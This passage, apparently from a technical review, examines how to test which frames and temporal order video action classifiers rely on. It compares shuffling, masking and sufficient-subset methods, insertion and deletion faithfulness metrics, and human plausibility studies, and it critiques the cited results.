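When the changes between successive frames are summed, the middle frames cancel out. In *RESUME*, a probe that used this kind of sum still changed its top answer on 68–71% of clips after reversal, compared with 75–86% for a probe that weighted the changes by when they occurred. One can test whether the middle frames matter by keeping the first and last frames of the subset in place and rearranging the others.

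The final frame might also be enough on its own. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* checked this by giving a model only the first or second half of each clip, with every frame shown twice to preserve the length. The gains depended on frame order and not mainly on the end state. In the pretending clip, the single-frame test already rules this explanation out, because the model's confidence is only 0.20 when it sees C alone.

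### Shuffling whole clips

The prediction on a whole clip can depend on frame order even when the prediction on a two-frame subset does not, so perturbing the whole clip is also useful. Shuffling is the usual method, but it does not always hide the original order. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) tested models on generated videos, some with an on-screen clock whose readings remain visible after shuffling. With the clock questions excluded, three models scored 9.9, 8.9 and 1.8 points higher on ordered frames than on shuffled ones. Ordinary clips contain similar clues, such as the level of water in a glass, so a classifier may classify a shuffled clip correctly by working out the original order.

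Researchers disagree about what to conclude when shuffling frames has no effect. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that shuffling raised Qwen3-VL's score from 0.5511 to 0.5538 on a set of emotional expressions. It calls this definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. *Watch, Don't Glance* cautions that a difference near zero does not establish that a model ignores temporal information.

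The cautious view is better supported. Shuffling may correct as many predictions as it spoils, which would leave the average unchanged. Counting how many individual predictions change would test this. A model may also ignore order when judging emotions but use it for a task that requires it. The same paper found large drops for two video networks without a language component, so order can matter to a network on these clips.

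The scale of the shuffling also affects the result. *MamBOA* (2026) cut diving videos into pieces of 32 frames and shuffled the pieces, which left the movement within each piece intact. Accuracy fell from 86.24% to 72.30%, so the network uses the order of the pieces but can classify most dives without it. At a smaller scale, *ORDO* kept pairs of neighbouring frames together while shuffling the rest. This recovered only 1.4 to 1.5 points compared with shuffling every frame, so most of the useful order was between the pairs.

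A forward-filled subset lacks most of the video's fine movement. If three widely spaced frames keep the confidence high, the classifier did not need the movement between them for that prediction, so only the coarser sequence remains to test.

### Shifting frames and changing their duration

One can test whether the model uses timing by keeping the frames in order and changing when they appear. If frames 6 and 11 are sufficient for a 16-frame clip, forward fill shows frame 6 in positions 1 to 10 and frame 11 in positions 11 to 16. One can then move the switch between them to position 4 or 15 and see whether the confidence changes.

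If moving the switch between the two frames doesn't change the classifier's confidence, the interval between the two events is unimportant for this pair. If it does, the classifier may be using timing, or it may be giving more weight to whichever frame lasts longer. Trying every switch position helps to distinguish these explanations. A steady rise in confidence as frame 11 takes up more of the clip suggests weighting, while a peak at a particular switch position suggests timing, although unfamiliar durations can also disturb a network.

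Another approach is to replace a frame with one from slightly earlier or later. Price and Damen (2020) tested how smoothly their attributions change by replacing one frame of a 16-frame sequence with a frame one to three places away. Larger shifts changed the attributions more, equally for earlier and later frames.

This does not show that the frame-relation network uses timing, because it receives frame features in order but not the times at which the frames occurred. A shift can affect it only by changing the picture. Changing durations is more informative for a 3D convolutional network or a video transformer, because each input position represents a moment in the clip.

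### Freeze and reverse masks

Mänttäri and colleagues made an early attempt to locate temporal evidence within a clip in 2020. They gave each frame a mask value and optimised the values to lower the class score while disturbing as little of the clip as possible. A freeze mask repeats the frame before the selected part, which stops the movement. A reverse mask plays the selected part backwards, which keeps the frames but changes their order.

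Mänttäri and colleagues compared I3D, a 3D convolutional network, with a convolutional LSTM, which reads frames one after another and carries information forward. They concluded from the learned masks that I3D concentrates on shorter events than the LSTM does.

A short mask doesn't necessarily mean weak temporal reliance, since a small disturbance may be enough to spoil the prediction. The mask's length also depends on how the optimiser balances mask size against the drop in score, so networks whose scores respond differently to masking can get masks of different lengths. A fairer comparison would measure how many frames must be masked to produce the same relative drop in each network's confidence.

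The two kinds of mask are more useful together. If freezing part of a clip lowers the score but reversing it does not, the classifier relies on something that changes in that part, but not on the direction of the change. Freezing also removes frames, though, so the classifier may only need a single informative frame that was removed. If reversing lowers the score too, the order of the frames also matters.

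Reversing a clip is a weak test of temporal reliance for actions that look the same in both directions, such as handclapping, an example from Mänttäri and colleagues. Reversal turns hands moving together into hands moving apart, but a clip of clapping contains both. A classifier could therefore track the hands' motion closely and still give the same answer for the reversed clip.

### Which positions matter

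Attributions can also show whether a class tends to depend on the beginning or the end of its clips. For each pair of positions in the sequence, Price and Damen counted how often the frame in one had a higher Shapley value than the frame in the other. Across Something-Something v2, middle frames had higher values on average than edge frames, but the first and last frames were often the most helpful or most harmful in a clip.

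Some classes departed from this pattern. For "plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most. Price and Damen explain that these frames distinguish the action from another class, plugging something in "but pulling it right out". For "moving something and something away from each other", the early frames contributed most, and the objects move further apart as the clip continues.

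These patterns suggest where to look, but the position of an important frame doesn't show that the model relies on order. A late frame may matter because it shows a cable still plugged in and no hand nearby, and it might have the same effect at the start of the clip. Moving the frame to the beginning and checking whether the confidence in "plugging something into something" falls would test this. Averages over a class can also hide clips in which the decisive event comes early.

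### Relations between frames and accuracy

Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, tested whether more accurate convolutional networks make better use of time. Many of these networks make a prediction at each frame position and then average the predictions. The researchers traced each prediction back through the network to estimate how much each input frame contributed to it. They then found the shortest run of consecutive frames around that position that accounted for at least 97.5% of the total contribution.

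For example, if a prediction at position 5 draws 60% of its relevance from frame 5 and 19% from each neighbouring frame, frames 4 to 6 account for 98%, so its temporal relevance is three frames. The clip's score averages this number over positions, giving more weight to those that support the class strongly.

As expected, a 16-frame I3D network had a higher average temporal relevance on Something-Something v2 (8.2 frames) than on Kinetics (6.6 frames). But across 15 networks, the correlation between average temporal relevance and accuracy was close to zero on reduced versions of both datasets.

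Changing the length of the temporal filters in one network, TAM2D, shows this clearly. These results are for 16 frames on the reduced Something-Something v2:

| Filter length | Temporal relevance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 frames | 8.0 frames | 68.6% |
| 5 frames | 11.5 frames | 68.7% |
| 7 frames | 13.4 frames | 68.1% |

Longer filters made each prediction draw on many more frames without improving accuracy. Fan and colleagues suspect that averaging predictions from the whole clip already supplies most of the long-range information a network needs. When they retrained networks to average fewer predictions, temporal relevance increased.

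They also checked the measure with a sliding window. For each prediction, they replaced the frames before the window with its first frame and the frames after it with its last. Accuracy levelled off with windows of about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something v2, even when the network received 32. This supports their finding that individual predictions use mostly nearby frames.

However, temporal relevance is not the same as temporal reliance, because a filter that averages neighbouring frames would spread relevance across them even if all the frames were identical. The lack of a correlation therefore shows that networks that mix information over longer stretches are not generally more accurate, but it doesn't show that using order or motion is unhelpful.

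Fan and colleagues also compared the classes they ranked as most temporal with those for which people needed to see the frames in order. They describe the agreement as poor, but with the 16-frame TAM2D network, 7 of the 18 temporal classes in Something-Something v2 matched, whereas a random choice would match about two. Only 3 of the 18 static classes matched. Most classes had an average relevance between 7.7 and 8.2 frames, so small differences decided much of the ranking. The study did not include transformers, so it provides limited evidence about current classifiers.

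### Clips that a classifier gets wrong

Wijayasingha uses sufficient subsets to explain several mistakes. In one, mc3-18 labels a UCF101 clip of handstand walking as handstand push-ups. Wijayasingha sorts the single frames sufficient for the push-ups label into three groups by how far the arms are extended. The frames from handstand walking could easily belong to these groups. Wijayasingha suggests that the classifier may not capture enough temporal information to distinguish the two actions.

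The classifier often mistakes handstand walking for push-ups. It labels only 20% of handstand-walking clips correctly, and nearly 30% of its errors on them are push-ups. It therefore labels about 24% of these clips as push-ups, slightly more than it labels correctly. But more than half of the clips receive some other label, which confusion with push-ups cannot explain.

Forward fill complicates the explanation because the person in a frozen clip stays in one place, as does someone doing push-ups. A classifier that uses movement might therefore label a frozen clip of handstand walking as push-ups. One could test this by freezing handstand-walking clips that mc3-18 classifies correctly. If the label changes to push-ups, movement was helping to separate the classes. If the label stays the same, the classifier can separate them by some static difference.

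V-JEPA 2 also mislabelled the real clip of pretending as "stuffing something into something". The subsets sufficient for "stuffing" come mainly from the early part of the clip. The subset for the true class includes the late frame where the person takes the object back, and on this subset the model's confidence in that class rises from 0.09 to 0.91.

This shows that the classifier can recognise pretending from frames of this clip, so some of the other frames must have been lowering its confidence. The rise is surprisingly abrupt. The starting confidence was 0.09, and the search stops adding frames as soon as the confidence reaches 0.081. If the subset has more than one frame, adding the last one raised the confidence from below 0.081 to 0.91.

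However, the procedure tends to produce such a result, because backward selection repeatedly keeps the frames that give the chosen class its highest confidence. A useful control would be to run the same search for other wrong classes that start near 0.09. If many of them also reach 0.9, the rise is due more to the search than to anything specific to pretending.

Wijayasingha concludes that the classifier overlooks the removal of the object. The early subsets alone do not establish this, because a sufficient subset can leave out frames that affect the classifier's output on the full clip. Removing the late frames from the full clip would test the conclusion directly. If confidence in "stuffing" stays the same, the classifier was ignoring those frames. If it rises, they counted against "stuffing", but not enough to change the prediction.

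Subsets from other clips make the explanation more plausible. The subsets for "pretending" typically cover the approach, the placing of the object and its removal. The subsets for "stuffing" form two groups, one with late frames and one without. The group without late frames may mean the classifier has learned that the start of the action is enough for "stuffing". But a classifier that would react if the object came out again could also produce this group, because most real stuffing clips end with the object inside, so their late frames would add little.

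The search sometimes raises confidence only slightly. In a third clip, somebody pushes a coin across a table to the edge. The true label is "moving something across a surface without it falling down", but V-JEPA 2 predicts "pushing something so that it almost falls off but doesn't". The subset for the true class leaves out most of the frames in which the coin is near the edge, yet confidence in that class rises only from 0.22 to 0.27.

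The search stops at 0.198 for this clip, so that figure is not the highest it could have found. A fair comparison of the two clips would use the highest confidence reached during backward selection in each. The mistake on the coin clip may also have been less serious, because both labels describe part of what happens.

### A suspicious result for "wash"

Temporal masks can also help find possible shortcuts across a dataset. Vasu and colleagues applied theirs to 200 clips from EGTEA Gaze+, grouped the clips by the verb that TSM predicted, and looked for verbs with high confidence and few selected frames.

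| Verb the classifier chose | Average confidence | Average frames kept, out of 8 | Number of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 89.5% | 0.8 | 5 |
| Cut | 84.9% | 1.4 | 10 |
| Move around | 77.6% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Close | 87.5% | 1.7 | 3 |

Washing takes time, so it is suspicious that the masks keep less than one frame on average. Vasu and colleagues hypothesise that the classifier recognises washing from a sink or running water, but they say that a mask alone does not establish that it uses a shortcut.

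The evidence is weak. An average of 0.80 frames over five clips means the mask kept four frames in total, so it kept none in at least one clip. Such a clip may still contain some movement, because the replacement method fills each position with a frame from another position and favours nearby frames.

Vasu and colleagues propose replacing every frame in the clip with the one whose appearance gives the strongest evidence. If the classifier predicts "wash" through a static shortcut, its confidence should stay high, while its confidence in a verb that depends on movement should fall. Testing several frames would be better than testing one, since a single frame may be unusually favourable. They also propose keeping the appearance and changing the path of the movement. If a hand moves through the water in an unrelated way and the classifier still predicts "wash" with the same confidence, the case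 for a shortcut is much stronger.

### Does having more subsets mean higher accuracy?

Wijayasingha suggests, based largely on one comparison, that relying on more subsets makes a classifier more robust. In that comparison, V-JEPA 2 had more subsets per clip and higher accuracy than TimeSformer.

The evidence from images is much broader. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, searched pictures for separate regions that each preserve the predicted class. They ran one network, ResNet-101, on 50,000 images and grouped the images by the number of regions:

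| Sufficient regions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.8% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 90.5% | 93.7% |

Across a range of image networks, including transformers, the average number of regions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy and predicted accuracy better than the networks' average confidence did.

But the count depends on how finely the search divides the input. Kawano and colleagues found fewer regions when they used coarser divisions, though the correlation with accuracy remained high as long as they used the same setting for every network. Wijayasingha's comparison lacks this control, because V-JEPA 2 receives 16 frames and TimeSformer receives 8. Removing V-JEPA 2's frames in neighbouring pairs would give both searches eight units.

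Two classifiers on one dataset also cannot establish a general relationship, and these two differ in design and training. Grouping a single classifier's clips by their number of subsets, as Kawano and colleagues did with images, would avoid both problems, but it would not show that more subsets cause better predictions. In their examples, pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings had more than five sufficient regions, while images with only one included plainer pizzas and pictures of other things. Some inputs may contain more evidence, which would both give them more subsets and make them easier to classify.

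The number of sufficient subsets also does not measure how well a classifier uses time. A clip with a cello in every frame could have 16 sufficient subsets of one frame each. The pretending clip has only one, because the classifier needs B and C together. If a classifier had learned to recognise pretending from a hand near a bag, such clips would have more sufficient subsets, even though the classifier would rely less on what happens to the object.

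## Testing the explanation against the model

A test of an explanation is useful only if the explanation could fail it. Backward selection returns only subsets that pass its threshold, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model responds to. Many other subsets of the clip might also pass, or the fill-in might be producing the model's confidence.

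### Curves and rates

*RISE* (2018), which explains image classifiers, introduced the two most common tests. The insertion test starts with an empty input, adds its parts in order of claimed importance, and records the class confidence after each addition. The deletion test starts with the complete input and removes the parts in the same order. Each test's score is the area under its confidence curve, which is the average confidence over all steps. A good ranking has a large insertion area and a small deletion area.

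The pretending clip gives these curves for backward selection's order (C, B, A) and for a random one:

| Frames added or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion in the order C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Insertion in random order (average) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Deletion in the order C, B, A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Deletion in random order (average) | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

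The first area is the average height of the three strips under the straight lines joining the four points, which is (0.125 + 0.525 + 0.875) / 3 = 0.51. Under forward fill, the curve needs a chosen starting value or must start at one frame.

A frame subset has no internal order, so it needs a different kind of score. The sufficiency score is the relative drop in confidence, the same quantity the search compares with its tolerance. Vasu and colleagues also report two fidelity rates over a set of clips. The first is the share of clips in which the kept frames preserve the predicted class, and the second is the share in which removing those frames changes the predicted class. With frame D as its subset, the cello clip would count towards the first rate but not the second.

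Both rates depend on how many frames the explanation keeps, so they mean little without that number. An explanation that kept the whole clip would always preserve the prediction, and removing all of its frames would usually change it.

### The benchmark for sufficient subsets

Wijayasingha compared backward selection with other ways of ordering frames, using the insertion area for the predicted class:

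| Order of frames | mc3-18, UCF101 | r3d-18, UCF101 | V-JEPA 2, Something-Something v2 | TimeSformer, Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 0.764 | 0.699 | 0.783 | 0.657 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.737 | 0.543 | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.597 | 0.591 | 0.477 |
| Representative frames (DINOv2 features) | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.605 | 0.498 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.657 | 0.555 | 0.573 | 0.463 |
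| Attention weights (STAA) | – | – | 0.468 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.657 | 0.556 | 0.572 | 0.460 |

The "representative" order favours frames that resemble the rest of the clip, based on features from DINOv2, a separate image network, and ignores the class. It did about as well as a random order on UCF101 and slightly better on Something-Something v2. Ordering frames by the attention they receive did worse than random on both transformers.

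Backward selection beat random order by 0.211 on V-JEPA 2 and by 0.107 on mc3-18. But part of this lead follows from the method, because the search keeps the set of frames with the highest confidence at every step, and the insertion curve plots the confidences of those same sets, with the same fill-in.

This effect can be large in an extreme case. If a classifier returned a random number between 0 and 1 for each selection of frames, a random order would have an average confidence of 0.50. Backward selection would average about 0.87, because it would choose the highest of 16 numbers, then of 15, and so on down to 2. Real classifiers give similar confidences to similar selections, so backward selection's built-in lead should be smaller, but the benchmark does not measure it. Scoring the same order with a different fill-in would give a better idea of its size.

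Grad-CAM never evaluates a filled clip, yet it came within 0.027 of backward selection on mc3-18. Most sufficient subsets for that network contain a single frame, so any method that places one good frame early will do well. The gap on V-JEPA 2 is much larger and more interesting, but the search also has more opportunity there to benefit from the way it is scored.

Wijayasingha also compared sufficiency scores, giving each competing method the same number of frames as the first sufficient subset. On mc3-18, the subsets from backward selection raised confidence by an average of 41% of its full-clip value. Grad-CAM's top frames raised it by 29%, while random frames lowered it by 13%. On r3d-18, backward selection raised confidence by 26%, and all the other methods lowered it.

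Clips with low initial confidence must dominate these averages. A clip that starts above 0.71 cannot gain 41%, because confidence cannot exceed 1. A rise from 0.10 to 0.50 is a 400% gain, which cancels out 40 clips that each lose 10%. The median would describe a typical clip better.

The sufficiency results for Something-Something v2 are unusable. The rows for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer are identical to four decimal places for all eight methods, although the two networks differ in design and take different numbers of frames. At least one row is probably a copying error, and we cannot tell which network the figures belong to. The insertion areas of the two networks differ, so this problem does not affect them.

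### Frames that are necessary but not sufficient

The usual tests use one ranking and track the confidence in one class. Vasu and colleagues instead test their pixel masks and frame masks separately. To test the frame mask, they first use the pixel mask to blur the unimportant regions of the clip, then freeze or restore frames in order of their frame-mask values. They track the confidence in the verb, or in the whole action if the classifier has only one output.

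They compared their method with Extremal Perturbation, which optimises a mask of fixed size, and with STEP, the 2020 method of Li and colleagues. Neither has a frame mask of its own, so they added one to each. These are the results with the TSM network:

| Dataset and method | Frames kept | Insertion area | Deletion area | Kept frames preserve the prediction | Removing them changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
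| EPIC-Kitchens-55: separate masks | 25% | 0.66 | 0.21 | 98% | 62% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55: Extremal Perturbation | 62% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 33% | 20% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55: STEP | 90% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 65% | 21% |
| EGTEA Gaze+: separate masks | 38% | 0.79 | 0.25 | 99% | 82% |
| EGTEA Gaze+: Extremal Perturbation | 62% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 87% | 11% |
| EGTEA Gaze+: STEP | 82% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 96% | 12% |
| Something-Something v2: separate masks | 22% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 13% | 62% |
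| Something-Something v2: Extremal Perturbation | 64% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 55% | 47% |
| Something-Something v2: STEP | 87% | 0.48 | 0.44 | 93% | 61% |

On the kitchen datasets, the separate masks select small sets of frames that are usually both sufficient and necessary. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, their deletion area is 0.21, compared with 0.50 for Extremal Perturbation.

On Something-Something v2, by contrast, the kept frames preserve the prediction in only 13% of clips, but removing them changes it in 62%. So in at least 49% of clips, the selected frames are necessary but not sufficient, like frame C of the pretending clip. Calling such frames "the evidence for the prediction" would leave out whatever they must be combined with to produce it.

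The necessity result is also the more stable of the two. In the 50-clip test of the flow term, larger masks preserved 47% of predictions, but removing their frames still changed 61%. But the result depends on the network. With TimeSformer on Something-Something v2, removing the selected frames changed 42% of predictions, compared with 46% for Extremal Perturbation and 48% for STEP, which removed far more frames.

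The comparison does not include random masks of the same size, and the competing masks are sometimes very poor, so it is hard to know how much credit a method deserves for beating them. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, for example, keeping only the frames that Extremal Perturbation selected preserved the prediction in 33% of clips, while removing those frames left it unchanged in 80%. On Something-Something v2, removing two random frames of eight might also change many predictions.

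### Whether insertion rewards larger masks

The separate masks usually lose to STEP on insertion area. Vasu and colleagues argue that the metric favours larger masks, and they give a proof. It compares a smaller mask, covering a share a₁ of the clip, with a larger one that covers a share a₂ and includes everything in the smaller mask. The proof assumes that:

- both masks have values close to 0 or 1 and rank their shared positions in the same order;
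- revealing more of the clip never lowers the confidence, and each addition within a mask helps no more than the one before;
- revealing anything outside a mask has no effect until the whole clip is visible;
- the confidence for the larger mask rises at a rate of at least σ between a₁ and a₂.

The two curves are identical up to a₁. The curve for the smaller mask then stays flat while the other keeps rising, which leaves a triangle between them:

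difference in area ≥ ½ σ (a₂ − a₁)².

For masks covering 25% and 75% of a clip and a rate of 0.4, the difference is at least 0.05.

Strictly, these assumptions contradict each other. When both tests have revealed every position except the same unselected one, the classifier receives the same input in both, yet the proof requires a higher confidence for the larger mask.

The idea behind the argument is still sound. A mask of zeros and ones does not rank the positions outside it, so the test has to reveal them in an arbitrary order. A larger mask ranks more of the clip and leaves fewer positions in arbitrary order. If both masks came with the same full ranking, their areas would be equal. Backward selection ranks every frame, so this bias does not affect Wijayasingha's benchmark.

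Vasu and colleagues also tested the effect without the assumptions. They built artificial masks by taking a fixed proportion of positions from a gradient-based ranking and choosing the rest at random, then enlarged each mask from 5% to 60% of the clip. When 90% of the positions came from the ranking, the insertion area rose from 0.314 to 0.505, while the deletion area fell from 0.242 to 0.218. When 10% came from the ranking, the insertion area rose from 0.282 to 0.328 and the deletion area fell from 0.268 to 0.236.

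Insertion is therefore more sensitive to mask size, though deletion also slightly favours larger masks. Some of the increase in insertion area is not bias, because a mask 12 times larger with the same proportion of well-chosen positions identifies 12 times as many of them and arguably deserves some credit for that.

### Problems with deletion

Vasu and colleagues prefer deletion, but they show how it can fail. When they made the penalty for highlighting pixels in discarded frames very weak on Something-Something v2, the frame mask collapsed. As a result, the kept frames preserved almost no predictions and the insertion area fell to 0.042, yet the deletion area was 0.026, which looks excellent on its own. The frame test starts from a clip that the pixel mask has already blurred, so the confidence may have been low before any frames were removed. It would help to report the confidence at the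 start of each curve, because a small deletion area is good evidence only when the curve starts high.

Earlier papers disagree about which test to trust. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for images because it starts near the real input, whereas insertion starts from a black picture and favours spread-out explanations. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that deletion-based tests tend to create adversarial inputs for video networks. A frame could then appear important only because removing it creates such an input.

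The fill-in can also determine which explanation ranks highest. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with linear models. Suppose a model multiplies its first input by 1 and its second by 3, then adds the results, and the inputs are 5 and 1. Setting an input to zero changes the score by 5 for the first and 3 for the second, so the first seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to an input changes the score by an average of 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the second seems more important. Each ranking is correct for the definition of removal it uses.

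Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking changed considerably depending on the fill-in. The insertion ranking was steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from inputs far from ordinary images. They suspect that the methods with the best insertion scores are those that get the network out of this unnatural range fastest. None of the fill-ins they compared both removed information well and kept the images natural. Video may behave differently, but a frame insertion test with forward fill also starts from an unusual input, a completely frozen clip.

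Even when insertion and deletion favour the same method, a third metric may favour another. Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on three video networks. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the effects of removing regions, had the best insertion and deletion areas. RISE did best on average drop, which blurs each region more heavily the less important it is and measures the loss of confidence. On TimeSformer, the loss was 0.8% for RISE and 11.2% for LIME. These tests used the same blur as the explanations, which could favour methods that fit that blur well. Gaya-Morey and colleagues recommend measuring how much random removal affects each network and accounting for that in the scores.

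### Frame rankings for VideoMamba

A method has less opportunity to exploit these tests if it never runs the classifier on altered clips. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for VideoMamba, a network that processes a clip's patches one after another and carries a running summary forward. READ calculates how much each patch contributed to the final summary, estimates the effect on the class score, and combines the results for each frame. It runs the classifier only once, on the original clip.

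They scored each method by its insertion area minus its deletion area, replacing removed frames with an average picture. These are the results for ranking whole frames with the small version of VideoMamba:

| Method | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 |
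| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| Middle frames first | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 |

COIN is a collection of instructional videos. MambaLRP traces the class score backwards through the network, and Layer-CAM combines gradients with internal features. The random score is slightly below zero, probably because the insertion steps keep 1/16 to 14/16 of the frames, while the deletion steps leave 2/16 to 15/16.

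READ ranks frames much better than chance, but it does not consistently outperform MambaLRP. MambaLRP did better on Something-Something v2 with all three sizes of VideoMamba, and on all three datasets with the smallest size. Across 54 combinations of dataset, network size, type of ranking and removal method, the two methods' average ranks did not differ significantly.

A good faithfulness score also does not rule out a bias towards certain frame positions. VideoMamba processes the first frame last in one of its two passes, which can inflate that frame's apparent contribution. MambaLRP had a better faithfulness score than READ on Something-Something v2, but with the small network it ranked the first frame highest in 36% of clips, compared with 7% for READ and about 6% expected by chance. On clips of pure noise, MambaLRP still gave earlier frames higher scores, while READ showed almost no such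 bias. Testing the explanation method on noise is therefore a useful extra check before concluding that a classifier relies on how actions begin.

VideoMamba can process a shorter sequence of patches, so frames can also be removed without filling the gaps. Trędowicz and colleagues used this as a second removal method, and it sometimes changed which version of READ looked best. When READ gave less weight to agreement between parts of the network, its ranking of regions within frames scored better if an average picture filled the gaps, but worse if the patches were dropped. Its ranking of whole frames scored better under both methods, so that result is more convincing.

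They also measured how often VideoMamba gave the right label when it received only the top-ranked frames, with the rest replaced by average pictures. Frames selected by either READ or MambaLRP gave higher accuracy than evenly spaced frames. On COIN, a moderate number of selected frames could give higher accuracy than the whole clip, so some of the discarded frames must have been pushing the network toward wrong labels.

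Finally, they replaced the trained weights with random ones and checked whether the explanations changed. On Something-Something v2, READ's original and new maps had a correlation of only 0.06. One could run the same test on backward selection. If it chose much the same frames for an untrained network, its choice would reflect the clip or the fill-in more than what the classifier had learned.

### A minimum protocol

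These results suggest four checks for any frame subset:

1. Compare the subset with random subsets of the same size. A 16-frame clip has only 560 subsets of three frames, so one can test them all. If 200 of them also preserve the prediction, the three frames the search returned are nothing special.

2. Repeat the test with a second fill-in, such as black frames after a search with forward fill. If the classifier accepts shorter clips, removing the frames outright is better still.

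3. Measure both sufficiency and necessity. Run the classifier on the subset alone, then on the clip without it, and report both confidences as well as whether the predicted class changes. If the search found several subsets, also remove them all together. Random removals of the same size show how much of the change comes from losing that number of frames.

4. Use a metric that the search did not optimise. For backward selection, the deletion area is suitable because the search tries few of the selections along that curve. Another option is to replace each selected frame with its immediate neighbour in the original video. In a seven-second clip at 25 frames per second, the neighbour is 0.04 seconds away and usually looks almost the same, but a 16-frame classifier would not normally receive it. If the confidence collapses after this replacement, the search probably found an accident of particular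 pixels.

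## Comparing the explanation with human judgement

A frame subset can pass all these checks and still look absurd to a viewer, because the checks measure only faithfulness to the classifier. They do not measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider good evidence. For example, if a classifier recognises cello playing from the stage curtain, a faithful explanation would select frames that show the curtain, and viewers would call it unreasonable. They would prefer an explanation that selected the bowing, even though it would misdescribe the classifier.

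A plausibility score can therefore be low either because the explanation method picked the wrong frames or because the classifier relies on evidence that people would not use. Testing faithfulness first helps to distinguish these two causes.

The main text of Wijayasingha's *Sufficient Frame Subsets* reports no human study, so the evidence here comes from studies of other kinds of explanation and from experiments on how people use frames and movement.

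### Ratings and preferences

The simplest design is to ask people whether an explanation looks right. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Exploración de las preferencias de usuarios expertos sobre las regiones de importancia*, recruited six people with experience in AI and explanation methods. Each rated the same 1,080 heatmaps, which took three to four hours. The heatmaps came from six methods, three networks and 60 clips that all three networks had classified correctly. For each heatmap, the experts saw the clip, its class and the 30% of regions that the method ranked highest, but not the name of the method. They rated how strongly they agreed that the highlighted regions seemed reasonable, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

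All six methods remove regions of the clip and measure how the prediction changes. They differ in how much they remove at a time:

| Method | Regions removed in each trial | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | About half, at random | 1.39 |
| LIME | About half, at random | 0.54 |
| Occlusion sensitivity | One block | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | Varying numbers | 0.36 |
| LOCO | One | −0.09 |
| Univariate predictors | All but one | −0.81 |

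RISE and LIME remove regions at the same rate, yet their ratings differ by 0.85. RISE produces smooth maps, whereas LIME's regions have hard edges, and the researchers suspect that the experts liked the smoothness. They ask whether blurring the other methods' maps would raise their ratings. If it did, the ratings would improve without the explanations becoming more accurate about the network.

The experts also liked maps that highlighted the person performing the action, so a faithful explanation of a network that relies on the background would get lower ratings. The ratings are therefore a poor way to find static shortcuts, since a method could score well by always highlighting people.

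With only six raters, it is unclear how far the results generalise. The significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat the 6,480 ratings as independent, although the ratings come from six people judging 60 clips. The large gap between RISE and univariate predictors is probably real, at least for these experts, but smaller differences are less reliable.

The ratings agree with only some of the tests run on the model. In *REVEX*, RISE did best on average drop, and LIME did best on insertion and deletion. Someone choosing a method by expert opinion would therefore pick a different one from someone choosing by deletion score. *REVEX* also measured how well the heatmaps located the relevant part of the picture. The highest accuracy on the pointing game, which checks whether a map's peak falls in the target region, was 53%.

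In another design, people see two explanations and choose the better one. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) used it in *TraCE* to evaluate a network that bases its predictions on "concepts". The network has concepts for objects, scenes and motion. Each motion concept is a cluster of similar paths that points follow through training clips, such as a leftward sweep.

Lee and colleagues recruited 50 adults online. Participants saw a clip with two explanations, each showing three concepts, and chose the one that better helped them understand the prediction. At least 93% of responses favoured TraCE over concepts based on human poses and over concepts described in words. About 78% favoured it over a method that shows heatmaps.

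In a second task, the same participants saw one concept beside the four clips that activated it most, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the movement. As a control, the researchers kept the clips and replaced the concept with a random one of the same type.

| Type of concept | Correct concept | Random concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement paths (TraCE) | 4.22 | 2.67 | 1.55 |
| Human poses | 2.52 | 2.55 | −0.03 |
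| Words | 2.27 | 1.86 | 0.41 |

The control is more informative than the preferences. Participants could clearly tell a correct movement path from a random one, but not a correct pose from a random pose. Lee and colleagues suggest that many clips showed simple actions whose poses look alike. Random movement paths also scored slightly higher than correct poses in the table, so some of the preference for TraCE may come from how its explanations look.

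A second study asked another 50 participants about explanations for answers to questions about videos. It included only cases where both models gave the same correct answer, so a wrong answer could not make one explanation look worse. Participants preferred TraCE in 70.4% of comparisons with word-based concepts and 85.6% of comparisons with poses.

These explanations came from different models, and each may accurately describe its own model's reasoning. The preferences show which model's explanations people find easier to follow, but not whether the explanations are faithful. Lee and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by switching off concepts that matched the true direction of movement, which lowered accuracy on one set of clips from 81.1% to 56.9%.

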